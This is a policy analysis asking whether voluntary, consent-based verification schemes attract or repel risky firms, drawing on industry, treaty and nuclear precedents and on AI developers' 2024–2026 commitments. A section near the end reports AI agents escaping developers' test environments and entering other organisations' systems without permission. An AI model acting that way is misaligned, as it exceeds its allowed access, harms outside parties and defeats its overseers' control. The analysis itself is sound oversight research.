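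The nuclear industry fits the theory less well. US utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Every operator of a US commercial reactor belongs, even though the institute's teams inspect plants closely and grade them, which the participation threshold predicts would keep the worst operators away. King and Lenox, drawing on Joseph Rees's history of the institute, attribute its success partly to the small number of companies and to regulation that limited competition between them. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission also backed the institute. The institute twice showed the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the commission ordered a shutdown. A utility that stayed out would still have faced the commission, so refusing the institute's inspections would have given it little protection.

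### Firms that report themselves

Under a policy dating from 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency reduces or waives penalties for firms that discover their own violations, report them promptly and correct them. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if the agency had recently inspected them, taken action against them or singled out their industry for extra attention.

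So the firms that volunteered were often those with the most reason to think they would be caught anyway. This fits the version of the model in which firms outside the scheme also risk exposure, because a firm that expects an inspection gives up little by confessing first. In a later study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that regulators inspected the self-reporting facilities less often afterwards, and that the facilities' compliance and environmental performance improved, so the lighter treatment seems to have been justified.

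*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) found that the violations firms chose to report tended to be minor, often failures of record-keeping or reporting. A firm can take part in good standing without disclosing its serious violations.

The promise of lighter scrutiny can also attract firms that break the rules. Innes and Sam (2008) studied another of the agency's voluntary programmes, a campaign to cut toxic emissions, and describe escaping costly inspections as one possible motive for joining such schemes. Fewer inspections save a careful firm some staff time, but they benefit a firm that is breaking the rules much more.

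### Do treaties constrain states or screen them?

Political scientists have argued over a similar problem with treaties, which also bind only those that consent. Most states comply with most of the treaties they sign. In the 1990s some lawyers, notably Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, took this as evidence that treaties can work without much enforcement. In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied that states may be signing treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. They measure a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it, and argue that deep treaties need enforcement. Even perfect compliance with a shallow treaty is weak evidence that the treaty changed anything.

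Under Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement, a member state can commit itself not to restrict payments for ordinary trade. Simmons (2000) found that states that had made this commitment were less likely to impose such restrictions, and concluded that the commitment constrained them. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, objected that the states that signed already differed from those that did not, partly in ways that economic statistics do not record. She estimated the decision to sign and the later behaviour together, allowing unrecorded factors to influence both. In her results, the commitment itself did little to constrain states.

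Simmons and Hopkins (2005) answered von Stein by matching each signatory with non-signatories that had seemed equally likely to sign, and still found an effect. The two studies disagree because their methods make different assumptions. Matching can only balance measured characteristics, such as trade or economic growth, so a government's private intentions may still bias the comparison. Von Stein's method allows for private intentions but must assume a particular statistical form for them.

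Both views in this dispute suggest that consent-based verification may miss the worst risks. If von Stein is right, states that sign a treaty were probably already inclined to comply, and the states that most needed constraining never signed. If Simmons and Hopkins are right, signing does some good, but only among the states that sign.

Treaties can also attract bad risks. The United Nations Convention against Torture relies mainly on governments' reports about themselves. Vreeland (2008) found that dictatorships that allow several political parties tend to practise more torture than other dictatorships, and are also more likely to join the convention. He suggests that their rulers join as a gesture, under pressure from domestic opponents. As with Responsible Care, an undemanding scheme tended to attract those that behaved worse.

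### The nuclear inspectors' Additional Protocol

The closest precedent for consent to intrusive inspection is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Until the 1990s, inspectors mainly checked the nuclear material that a state had declared. Iraq joined the treaty and accepted these inspections while running a secret weapons programme that became known only after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspections were lax enough that a state intending to cheat could join the treaty at an acceptable risk of being caught.

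In 1997 the agency's board approved a stricter model agreement, the Additional Protocol, which each state may accept or decline. A state that accepts must declare much more about its nuclear industry and let inspectors visit undeclared locations at short notice and take environmental samples. By the start of 2025 the protocol was in force in about 140 states.

Adverse selection would mean that states with something to hide refused the protocol. Between 1991 and 2011, the agency's board found six states in breach of their inspection agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Romania, Libya and Iraq later brought the protocol into force, but only after abandoning their secret work or changing their government. North Korea left the treaty. Syria had not signed the protocol by the start of 2025. Iran signed in 2003 and applied the protocol without ratifying it, but stopped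 in 2006 after the board reported it to the UN Security Council. It applied the protocol again from 2016 and stopped in 2021 in response to American sanctions. All six were therefore outside the protocol during their serious conflicts with inspectors or stopped applying it soon afterwards.

That is the best evidence in any of these cases that violators tend to stay out. But six states make a small sample, and the agency looked hardest at states it already suspected. The protocol has also exposed at least one violator that accepted it. South Korea brought the protocol into force in February 2004 and in August disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny quantity of uranium four years earlier.

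Several states refused for reasons that have little to do with cheating:

- **Brazil** has said that it will not accept new obligations until the nuclear powers disarm. It already shares a joint inspection agency with Argentina, which had also not signed by the start of 2025. Brazil is protective of its centrifuge designs as well, and in 2004 it hid the machines behind panels. Inspectors settled for a view of the surrounding pipes and valves.
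- **Egypt** objects to further commitments while Israel remains outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.
- **Saudi Arabia** had not signed by the start of 2025 either. Its crown prince said in 2018 that the country would develop a nuclear weapon if Iran did, so its refusal is harder to dismiss.

Many of the remaining holdouts are small states with almost no nuclear material, for which the protocol is mostly paperwork. The holdouts also include proven violators, states protecting secrets or making a political point, and states that have not got round to joining, so a refusal alone does not show which kind of state is refusing.

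### Does strictness explain the pattern?

The table sets out the main cases, starting with those that checked least.

| Scheme | How members were checked | Who joined |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Firms assessed themselves; no expulsions | Dirtier firms were more likely to belong |
| Convention against Torture | Mainly governments' own reports | Among dictatorships, those with several parties, which tend to torture more |
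| TRUSTe privacy seal | Mostly self-assessment; two certificates revoked in ten years | Untrustworthy sites were more than twice as likely to hold it |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | Detailed examination of applicants | Slightly safer sites, but perhaps by chance |
| Voluntary Protection Programs | Injury record and site inspection | Safer workplaces, partly because of the entry rule |
| Additional Protocol | Short-notice visits to undeclared sites | Most states; three of six known violators outside |
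| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | Close inspection, with a regulator behind it | Every US operator |

Adverse selection into lax voluntary schemes is well supported. It appeared in three schemes that otherwise had little in common, with companies, websites and governments as members. There was also little evidence that members improved while in such schemes.

The evidence on strict schemes is weaker, but it suggests that bad actors tend to stay out. Having cleaner members does not prove this, because an entry test can reject bad applicants who are eager to join. Few schemes left a record of refusals. Strictness does seem to reduce uptake, as in the Better Business Bureau's two seals and the small membership of the workplace-safety programme, though the Additional Protocol is both strict and widely accepted. Some states have had other reasons to accept it, including pressure from trading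 partners.

The nuclear utilities show that the pattern depends on what happens to those that refuse. Strict inspection did not drive them away, because any that refused would have faced a backstop. Firms that reported their own violations to the Environmental Protection Agency behaved in much the same way when they expected an inspection.

### How far do AI developers resemble these cases?

AI developers share the chemical industry's motive for joining a voluntary scheme. One company's accident can damage the reputation of all of them, and a scheme offers some protection against that damage and against regulation. Nash describes industries that adopt codes as ones the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy, which could fit AI companies too. If an AI scheme relied on published safety policies and self-assessment, Responsible Care would be a reasonable guide to the results. Outside certification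 would not help much if the certifier checked only that a policy existed.

The leading AI developers are closer in number to the nuclear utilities than to the roughly 1,500 chemical firms that King and Lenox studied. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and a small group can watch one another and put pressure on a holdout. But the utilities barely competed and lost little by sharing safety lessons, whereas AI developers compete hard and have secrets to protect. Brazil's panels are a better comparison on secrecy, and they suggest that some refusals could be settled by agreeing on what inspectors may see.

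No government can compel another to sign a treaty, so the record of the Additional Protocol shows what consent achieves when there is little else. A company usually has a government above it that could legislate, which makes the threat behind a voluntary scheme more credible than it is between states. But a private company can refuse inspection without explaining itself to anyone, whereas a state has embassies and allies that can ask why it refused.

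The violations also differ. Chemical firms emitted pollutants every year, mostly legally, so researchers could compare averages. A forbidden training run might happen only once, and averages are a poor guide to such rare events. The nuclear cases are closer because inspectors were looking for a single hidden programme.

Researchers could detect selection in these schemes only because they had information about outsiders that did not depend on anyone's consent. King and Lenox used emissions reports that the law required from both members and non-members, and Edelman used software that could visit any website. Nobody has a comparable record of how often AI developers break safety rules, so the operators of an AI scheme could not measure whether it was attracting the worst firms or losing them.

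## Which AI firms have joined, and which have not?

It is fairly easy to find out which AI developers have joined voluntary schemes. Since 2024, the leading American developers have had four main opportunities to do so: the commitments at an AI summit in Seoul, testing agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and an accord at the White House. None of the four verifies an AI agreement, and the access they give outsiders ranges from published documents only to unreleased models with the safeguards removed.

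The table shows where eight companies stood in early December 2026.

| Company | Seoul commitments | CAISI testing agreement | EU code of practice | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May 2024 | August 2024, since renegotiated | By August 2025 | 29 September 2026 |
| Anthropic | May 2024 | August 2024, since renegotiated | By August 2025 | 29 September 2026 |
| Google | May 2024 | 5 May 2026 | By August 2025 | 29 September 2026 |
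| xAI | May 2024 | 5 May 2026 | By August 2025, safety chapter only | 29 September 2026 |
| Microsoft | May 2024 | 5 May 2026 | By August 2025 | Attended, did not sign |
| Meta | May 2024 | Not signed by June 2026, unclear since | Refused, July 2025 | 29 September 2026 |
| Amazon | May 2024 | None known | By August 2025 | Attended, did not sign |
| Nvidia | After the summit | None known | Not a signatory | 29 September 2026 |

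OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have joined all four schemes. Each of the other five companies in the table has stayed out of all or part of at least one, and the holdouts differ by scheme. Microsoft is missing only from the accord, while Meta signed the accord but refused to sign the code. Among developers outside the table, the French company Mistral signed both the Seoul commitments and the European code, and no major Chinese developer has signed the code.

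### Seoul: a promise to publish

In May 2024, 16 companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom. Four more, including Nvidia, joined later. Each promised to publish a safety policy before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In it, each company had to state which risks it would consider intolerable and what it would do as its models approached them. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits.

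Outsiders see only what each company publishes. Nobody has a right to check whether a company follows its own policy, so the chance of catching a violation is close to zero. The model of participation predicts that even risky firms will accept such terms, and all eight companies in the table did.

The promise was also shallow for some signatories, in the sense that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom used for treaties, meaning that it required little they would not have done anyway. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already published policies of this kind before the summit. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their first ones in February 2025, so the commitment may have influenced them. xAI published a draft that month, missed its own deadline for finishing it, and released the final version in August. In 2025 METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, listed twelve companies with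 such policies. All twelve had signed in Seoul, but eight other signatories were not on the list.

### CAISI: access to the models

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. It made its first agreements with developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* described the agreements as the first of their kind, and MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, dates them to August 2024. The centre has since renegotiated both to match the Trump administration's priorities. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) said they were ongoing, with updated memorandums of understanding.

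On 5 May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements let the government evaluate models before public release and again afterward. Developers often hand over versions with reduced or no safeguards so that testers can measure what a model can do, not just what it refuses to do. Experts from other agencies may take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

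This is the deepest access that any of the four schemes clearly provides. It would help a verifier check a capability ban or a testing rule, but would do little for a cap on computation, because NIST describes access to models and a verifier would need access to chip logs and data centres. CAISI's testers are also not looking for violations, since the firms have accepted no rules that a test result could break. NIST expects the work to lead to voluntary product improvements and mentions no penalties. It also describes CAISI as the industry's main point of contact in the government, which is an unusual role for an inspector.

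CAISI therefore resembles the scheme that inspects strictly and punishes lightly, which attracted every firm in the ten-firm example. Fear of stricter rules may also have encouraged firms to join. Axios noted that the May announcement came a day after reports that the administration was considering more oversight, possibly including approval of new models before release. The companies must have been negotiating for longer than a day, but they may well have known what officials were considering. American factories similarly reported their own pollution violations more often when they expected an inspection.

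Meta was the only major American developer outside the evaluations, according to a New York Times report that Herald Business, a South Korean newspaper, relayed in June. The report said that the other five had all submitted their latest models, and that officials were pressing Meta to sign and had exchanged confidential emails with the company. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) also described White House pressure on Meta to join. It is unclear whether Meta has signed since.

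The value of this access depends on who receives the findings. By November 2026 the centre had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. If developers come to expect political officials to see and use unfavourable results, they will have more to lose by joining, and the firms with the worst results will have the most reason to leave.

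The government has a separate voluntary framework for testing whether models can carry out cyberattacks. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) traces it to an executive order of 2 June. The White House said on 3 August that the framework was complete, but *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had not released the document, the measurements or a starting date. The table has no column for this framework because outsiders could not tell what joining would involve.

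### The European code: reports to a regulator

The European Union's AI Act places duties on all companies that offer general-purpose AI models, whether or not they sign the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The code is one way to show compliance, and it offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than other ways would.

The code has three chapters. The transparency chapter commits a company to documenting its model on a standard form, and the copyright chapter commits it to adopting a policy for complying with copyright law. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. It commits a company to a written process for managing severe risks and to sending a report on each of these models to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises the law. The regulator therefore sees much more than the public does, but mostly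 in documents the company wrote.

Companies with models already on the market had to sign before 1 August 2025. Kroet's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* lists Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the first to sign. By September 2026 the Commission's list had shrunk to 21 full signatories, but it still included all six of these companies, as well as Anthropic.

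Google signed despite complaining that the law and the code could slow down AI in Europe, so a company that signs a scheme does not always approve of it. Meta refused to sign. xAI accepted only the safety chapter, which matters most to a verifier worried about dangerous models, and must show in other ways that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

Meta has refused to join but still publishes information about its safety testing. Its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, which runs to more than 150 pages, documents the evaluations Meta ran before releasing the Muse Spark model in April 2026. Meta tested the model both with and without protections, much as CAISI's evaluators do. It has also said that such reports will cover its risk assessments, its reasons for releasing a model and the places where its tests fell short. Outsiders can learn a lot from this, but Meta chose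 the tests and wrote up the results.

Meta's absence also matters more than it did when the company was further behind its rivals. In October it released Muse Wonder. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta considers the model equal to ChatGPT and Claude at coding and at financial and legal work. Meta published no benchmarks to support this. The first Muse Spark had scored 52 on one index, against 57 for the leading models.

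### The White House accord: an auditor who reports to the board

President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) names the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. In December the White House listed SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, in place of xAI, which SpaceX had bought earlier in the year.

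The accord describes four layers of control:

- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. This includes making sure that they do not hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator checks it again.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

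The accord creates no legal duty and has no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, quote him as saying the companies would be policing each other. The accord originally had no timetable, but on 3 December the signatories met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some dates. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then.

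Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They report to a committee of the company's own board, and the accord does not require the company to show the results to a government. An auditor with broad access could perhaps learn more than CAISI does, since the accord covers controls during training as well as the finished model. But each company will choose its own auditor, an arrangement that AI Frontiers criticised for rewarding leniency.

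Zuckerberg was the accord's main architect. *Zuckerberg drafted Trump's AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that he first discussed the idea with House Speaker Mike Johnson while seated together at the state dinner for President Xi. He then sent a draft to other executives, and Huang helped to gather support. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the executives agreed on the text, but neither company signed.

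### Are the holdouts less careful?

If the main objection to consent-based verification is right, the firms that stay out should have worse safety records than those that join. Researchers have no count of violations to compare, but several organisations have graded developers on their published policies and practices.

The best known of these is the AI Safety Index, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. A panel of experts grades each company on matters such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and openness. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D.

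This seems to support the objection. The three companies with the best grades have joined every scheme, while Meta, with one of the worst, stayed out of the two that give public officials the most to look at. But only five American companies had grades, and only one of them was a holdout from CAISI. If joining had nothing to do with safety, that holdout would still be one of the two lowest-ranked companies 40% of the time. The grades also depend partly on whether a company answered the institute's own survey, so a firm that generally avoids outside scrutiny would get a lower grade even if its models were just as safe.

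SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, ranked the companies differently in July 2025, when it rated how well they managed the risks of their models. Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. Meta was slightly ahead of Google DeepMind and xAI, which both later signed testing agreements with CAISI. A gap of two to four points is too small to show that Meta was safer, but the scores are not evidence that it was much worse either.

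Both assessments predate the 2026 agreements, so they show what Google DeepMind and xAI were like before joining CAISI, without any improvement that its testing brought. OpenAI and Anthropic, however, had signed with CAISI in August 2024, so membership may have helped raise their scores. Both assessments are also old for an industry that changes so quickly. Since SaferAI rated Meta, the company has rebuilt its AI unit and published a long safety report for Muse Spark.

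OpenAI scored highest in Wang and colleagues' study of the earlier White House commitments, and it has joined all four of the later schemes. This fits the objection, though the study counted only public evidence.

The Seoul commitments fit the pattern of adverse selection less well. Meta published its safety policy on time, as did Microsoft and Amazon, which later declined the accord. xAI, which joined CAISI, finished its policy about six months late. Google DeepMind has joined all of these schemes, yet 60 British parliamentarians accused it in August 2025 of breaking its Seoul commitments, because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and did not publish details of its safety tests until weeks later.

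The evidence therefore slightly favours the objection for CAISI and the European code. It shows almost nothing about the accord, because neither assessment graded Microsoft or Amazon. Grades for published policies may also be a poor guide to how likely a company is to commit violations, since a company planning a secret training run could have an excellent safety policy.

### Meta and Microsoft

Meta's choices match the theory fairly closely. It refused the European code, which a regulator backs, and had not accepted CAISI's tests by June 2026, when officials were asking it to. It then drafted a scheme under which companies hire their own auditors and face no penalties. A firm that is likely to break the rules might also avoid strict schemes and join a lax one for the reputation it gives.

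However, a careful firm that disliked regulators, or that wanted to protect its secrets from officials, might also make these choices. A company is less likely to suffer a damaging leak of its secrets if it picks its own auditor than if it gives unreleased models to a government. Meta also helped write the accord, and people tend to prefer rules they have written.

Microsoft gives its models to CAISI's evaluators and has accepted the whole European code, but it did not sign the accord, the weakest of the three recent schemes. Amazon also accepted the code and declined the accord. Fear of inspection cannot explain these two refusals, because the accord involves less outside scrutiny than Microsoft had already accepted.

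Even a firm that does not fear inspection will decline to join if the drawbacks outweigh the benefits. Microsoft might have gained little from the accord because it already belonged to stricter schemes, and it might have disliked signing a text drafted by a competitor. Its refusal is poor evidence that it intended to cheat, because the accord would have done little to expose such an intention.

Researchers who looked only at the accord would have classed Microsoft as a holdout and Meta as a leader, the reverse of what the European code alone would have suggested. A firm that refused every scheme involving real access would fit the objection much better than one that refused a single scheme. Of the companies in the table, Meta and Nvidia come closest to refusing every such scheme, though Nvidia mainly sells chips to the others.

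### The agents that broke out

In 2026, several AI models got out of their developers' test environments while working as agents, meaning they could take many steps on their own, such as running programs and connecting to other computers. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from an evaluation and then entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed incidents in which their models got out of test environments.

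OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the three companies with known break-outs, belong to all four schemes in the table, so they were among the most willing to accept outside scrutiny. Meta, the third, was outside the European code. It disclosed its incident in August, less than two months after reports that it had not signed with CAISI.

One interpretation is that break-outs are accidents, and that a company that joins a scheme in good faith can still lose control of a model during a test. CAISI had been testing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models under agreements dating from 2024, and this did not prevent the incidents. If so, whether a company has joined is a poor measure of its safety, and a verifier who concentrated on companies that have not joined would overlook serious problems among members.

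The other reading is that members' failures are the ones that become known. A company can disclose a break-out only if its monitoring is good enough to notice it, and it must then choose to tell the public. The companies that do both may well be the ones that are also comfortable with outside testing. Anthropic may have more known cases because it had more accidents, searched harder for them, or was more willing to admit them.

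Suppose a careful firm has two break-outs a year and discloses three-quarters of them, while a careless firm has six and discloses a quarter. The public would hear of an average of 1.5 a year from each, so the firms would look equally safe even though the careless one has three times as many break-outs. If the careless firm disclosed only a tenth, it would look safer than the careful one.

Meta's disclosure shows that a company can admit a failure without belonging to the stricter schemes. But we cannot infer from it why Microsoft, Google and xAI have disclosed no break-outs. They may have had none, may not have noticed any, or may have kept quiet.

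The break-outs also test only part of the objection, which applies mainly to companies that intend to break a rule. None of the three companies was bound by an agreement at the time, and the reported incidents happened during the companies' own tests. No public record from 2026 identifies a company that intends to break a rule.

The accord came a few weeks after these disclosures and includes a commitment to keep models from hacking into other systems in unintended ways. All three companies with known break-outs signed it. Similarly, the chemical industry launched Responsible Care after the accident at Bhopal, and the dirtier firms were more likely to belong. The AI companies may have learned from their accidents, or they may have wanted a public commitment to protect them after bad publicity. The auditors' findings could help show which, if the companies publish them.

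## What can be inferred from a refusal?

A refusal is evidence about a firm if careful firms lose little by consenting. People can then reasonably suspect a firm that declines, and fear of that suspicion may persuade it to consent. This is the strongest reply to the objection to consent-based verification, which assumes that inspectors learn nothing about the firms that stay out.

### The unravelling argument

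The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately developed this reply in 1981. Grossman studied sellers who know the quality of their goods, and Milgrom studied a salesman who can withhold facts from a buyer but cannot lie. Both concluded that, under the right conditions, informed people end up revealing almost everything. Economists call this process unravelling.

It requires that disclosure costs nothing, that the audience can check whatever a firm discloses, and that the audience knows each firm has something to disclose. Take the ten firms from the model of participation, whose violation propensities run from 0.05 to 0.50 in steps of 0.05. Suppose each can prove its propensity for free and customers prefer safer firms.

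1. If no firm discloses, customers assume the average, 0.275, for all ten. The firm at 0.05 is much safer than that, so it discloses.
2. The nine silent firms now average 0.30. The firm at 0.10 looks worse than it is, so it discloses too.
3. The remaining eight average 0.325, and the firm at 0.15 discloses. Every disclosure raises the average of the firms still silent, which gives the safest of them a reason to speak.
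4. Eventually only the firms at 0.45 and 0.50 are silent, and customers assume 0.475 for both. The firm at 0.45 discloses, and customers correctly conclude that the last silent firm is the riskiest.

Good AI firms can prove their quality through verification, unlike the owners of good cars in Akerlof's used-car market, who withdraw because they cannot prove that their cars are good. Bad firms can therefore no longer pass as good ones.

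Suspicion of firms that refuse could repair a consent-based scheme. In the earlier example, when inspectors catch 80% of violations, joining is worth 11 to a firm before it considers the risk of being caught, and the five riskiest firms stay out. If refusing also lost a firm trust worth 10, joining would be worth 21 relative to refusing. The participation threshold would rise from 0.275 to 0.525, and all ten firms would join without a legal duty.

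### Why firms stay silent anyway

Disclosure is rarely free. Suppose a firm gains $1 million for each percentage point by which customers think it safer, and that proving its propensity costs $11 million. The safest firm gains $22.5 million by disclosing, so it discloses, and the next four follow. The remaining firms average 0.40, so the firm at 0.30 would gain only $10 million by disclosing. It stays silent, and so do the four riskier firms. Customers treat all five as equally risky, which overstates the risk of the firm at 0.30 and understates that of the firm at 0.50.

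Some careful firms also have trade secrets that give them a reason to refuse verification. A developer protecting a valuable training method may refuse, and customers who don't know about the secret group it with the riskiest firms.

A developer may refuse verification because it has not yet run the relevant tests or because its results are inconclusive. Customers cannot easily distinguish such a developer from one that is hiding bad results, so a risky firm can pass as one that is merely unprepared.

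Disclosures about AI are also hard to check. A developer can open every data centre it owns to inspectors and still be unable to prove that it isn't renting another one. Under a computation cap, even the most careful firm cannot fully distinguish itself from one with a hidden site, so the first step of the unravelling is weaker than in the example.

Finally, audiences may not be suspicious enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game. The sender sees a whole number from 1 to 5 and either shows it to the receiver or shows nothing. The receiver then guesses the number, earning more for an accurate guess, while the sender earns more for a high one. Because showing the number is free and the sender cannot lie, the sender should show any number above 1, and a receiver who sees nothing should guess 1.

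In the experiment, senders disclosed high numbers and withheld low ones, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about the withheld numbers. How much the senders withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to guess, and their expectations were accurate on average. For example, if receivers typically guess 2.5 when they see no number, a sender with a 1 or a 2 does better by withholding it. The withheld numbers then average 1.5, so receivers overestimate them by one point.

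The game had no costs, secrets or missing evidence, so the unravelling stopped only because of how the players reasoned. A government department buying an AI system would presumably think harder than a player in a short game for small sums. But Jin and colleagues found that players lacked scepticism when they did not get repeated feedback, and AI firms' customers get little feedback. If nobody inspects a firm, its customers may never find out what it was hiding.

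### How much a refusal shows

Both careful and reckless firms refuse, so a refusal does not prove that a firm is a violator. Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is one, based on how often each kind of firm refuses.

Suppose that one firm in ten is a violator and that 90% of violators refuse inspection. Out of 100 firms, 10 are violators and 9 of them refuse. If 30% of the 90 compliant firms also refuse, that adds 27 refusers. The probability that a refuser is a violator is then 9 out of 36, or 25%. If only 2% of compliant firms refuse, they add 1.8 refusers, and the probability is 9 out of 10.8, or 83%. In general, if r is the share of compliant firms that refuse,

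P(violator, given a refusal) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × r)

The table gives the result for several values of r. The last column repeats the calculation for an industry where only one firm in a hundred is a violator.

| Compliant firms that refuse (r) | Refuser is a violator, if 1 firm in 10 is | Refuser is a violator, if 1 firm in 100 is |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1% |
| 30% | 25% | 3% |
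| 10% | 50% | 8% |
| 2% | 83% | 31% |

Violators refuse at the same rate in every row, so the rows differ only in how often compliant firms refuse. The less often compliant firms refuse, the more strongly a refusal suggests a violation. In the first row, both kinds of firm refuse equally often, so a verifier learns nothing from a refusal. Full unravelling would be a further row with r at zero, where every firm that refuses is a violator.

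A scheme's designers can make refusals more informative by removing good reasons to refuse. If inspectors can confirm what they need without seeing a firm's secrets, fewer careful firms will refuse, and the firms that still refuse will look more suspicious. The higher participation would make this change worthwhile even if nobody drew conclusions from refusals.

A refusal can also lower the probability that a firm is a violator. Suppose 10 of 100 firms are violators, and a scheme is so lax that violators like it for the reputation it gives. If only 10% of violators refuse, while 30% of compliant firms do, then one violator and 27 compliant firms refuse. The probability that a refuser is a violator is then under 4%, compared with 10% for all firms.

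The chance that a refuser is a violator depends heavily on the share of violators among AI firms, which is unknown. If only one firm in a hundred breaks the rules, a refuser is probably innocent even when compliant firms hardly ever refuse.

### The UK AI Security Institute loses its early access

An episode in September 2026 shows how misleading a refusal can be. The British government set up its AI Security Institute in November 2023, and leading developers have let it test models before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to demand this access and relies on the companies' goodwill.

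In early September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that the company had never bypassed the institute before. The same week, the institute tested OpenAI's new Astra model. Anthropic's announcement said that only a set of American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 and that the company was working with the US government to widen access. Someone who knew only these facts might have concluded that OpenAI had less to hide than Anthropic.

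On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the British testers until the US government had reviewed them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The official's justification for reviewing them first was that "they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Both companies declined to comment.

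Access returned after 17 days. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites the Telegraph's report that the reversal followed lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister.

It is not entirely clear that the request explains the decision about Mythos 5.1, which became public two weeks before Politico's report, although Butcher writes that it does. The official told Politico that the government had applied this policy to every new frontier model. That would fit Butcher's explanation, but it would make it odd that the institute could test Astra. Perhaps American officials had finished with Astra by then. Anthropic also had its own reasons to be careful, since the Trump administration had temporarily banned exports of an earlier generation of the model that summer.

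If Anthropic refused because the White House asked it to, the refusal was very weak evidence about the company. Careful and reckless companies would both be likely to comply with such a request, so they would refuse at similar rates, as in the first row of the table. However, a company with an embarrassing test result would have welcomed the request, because it could withhold its model without attracting suspicion. Refusals become less informative as governments intervene like this more often.

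### The reasons that firms give

A verifier could ask a firm why it refused. The answer will be self-interested, but the verifier can compare it with what the firm does elsewhere and with what other firms do in the same position.

Meta publicly explained its refusal of the European code. On 18 July 2025, Joel Kaplan, the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the code "introduces a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and contains measures that go far beyond the AI Act. Jackson (2025) reports in *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* that Kaplan also shared the concerns of 40 large businesses that had petitioned for a pause, and warned that the rules would hold back advanced AI in Europe.

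Other companies had similar complaints. A group representing Apple, Google and Meta asked the EU that month to delay the AI Act by at least two years, and the EU refused. So Meta doesn't seem to have invented its reason. But Google had much the same complaint and signed anyway, so the complaint alone doesn't explain Meta's refusal.

The AI Act binds Meta whether or not it signs the code, but a company that believes the code requires more than the law could reasonably prefer to comply with the law in its own way.

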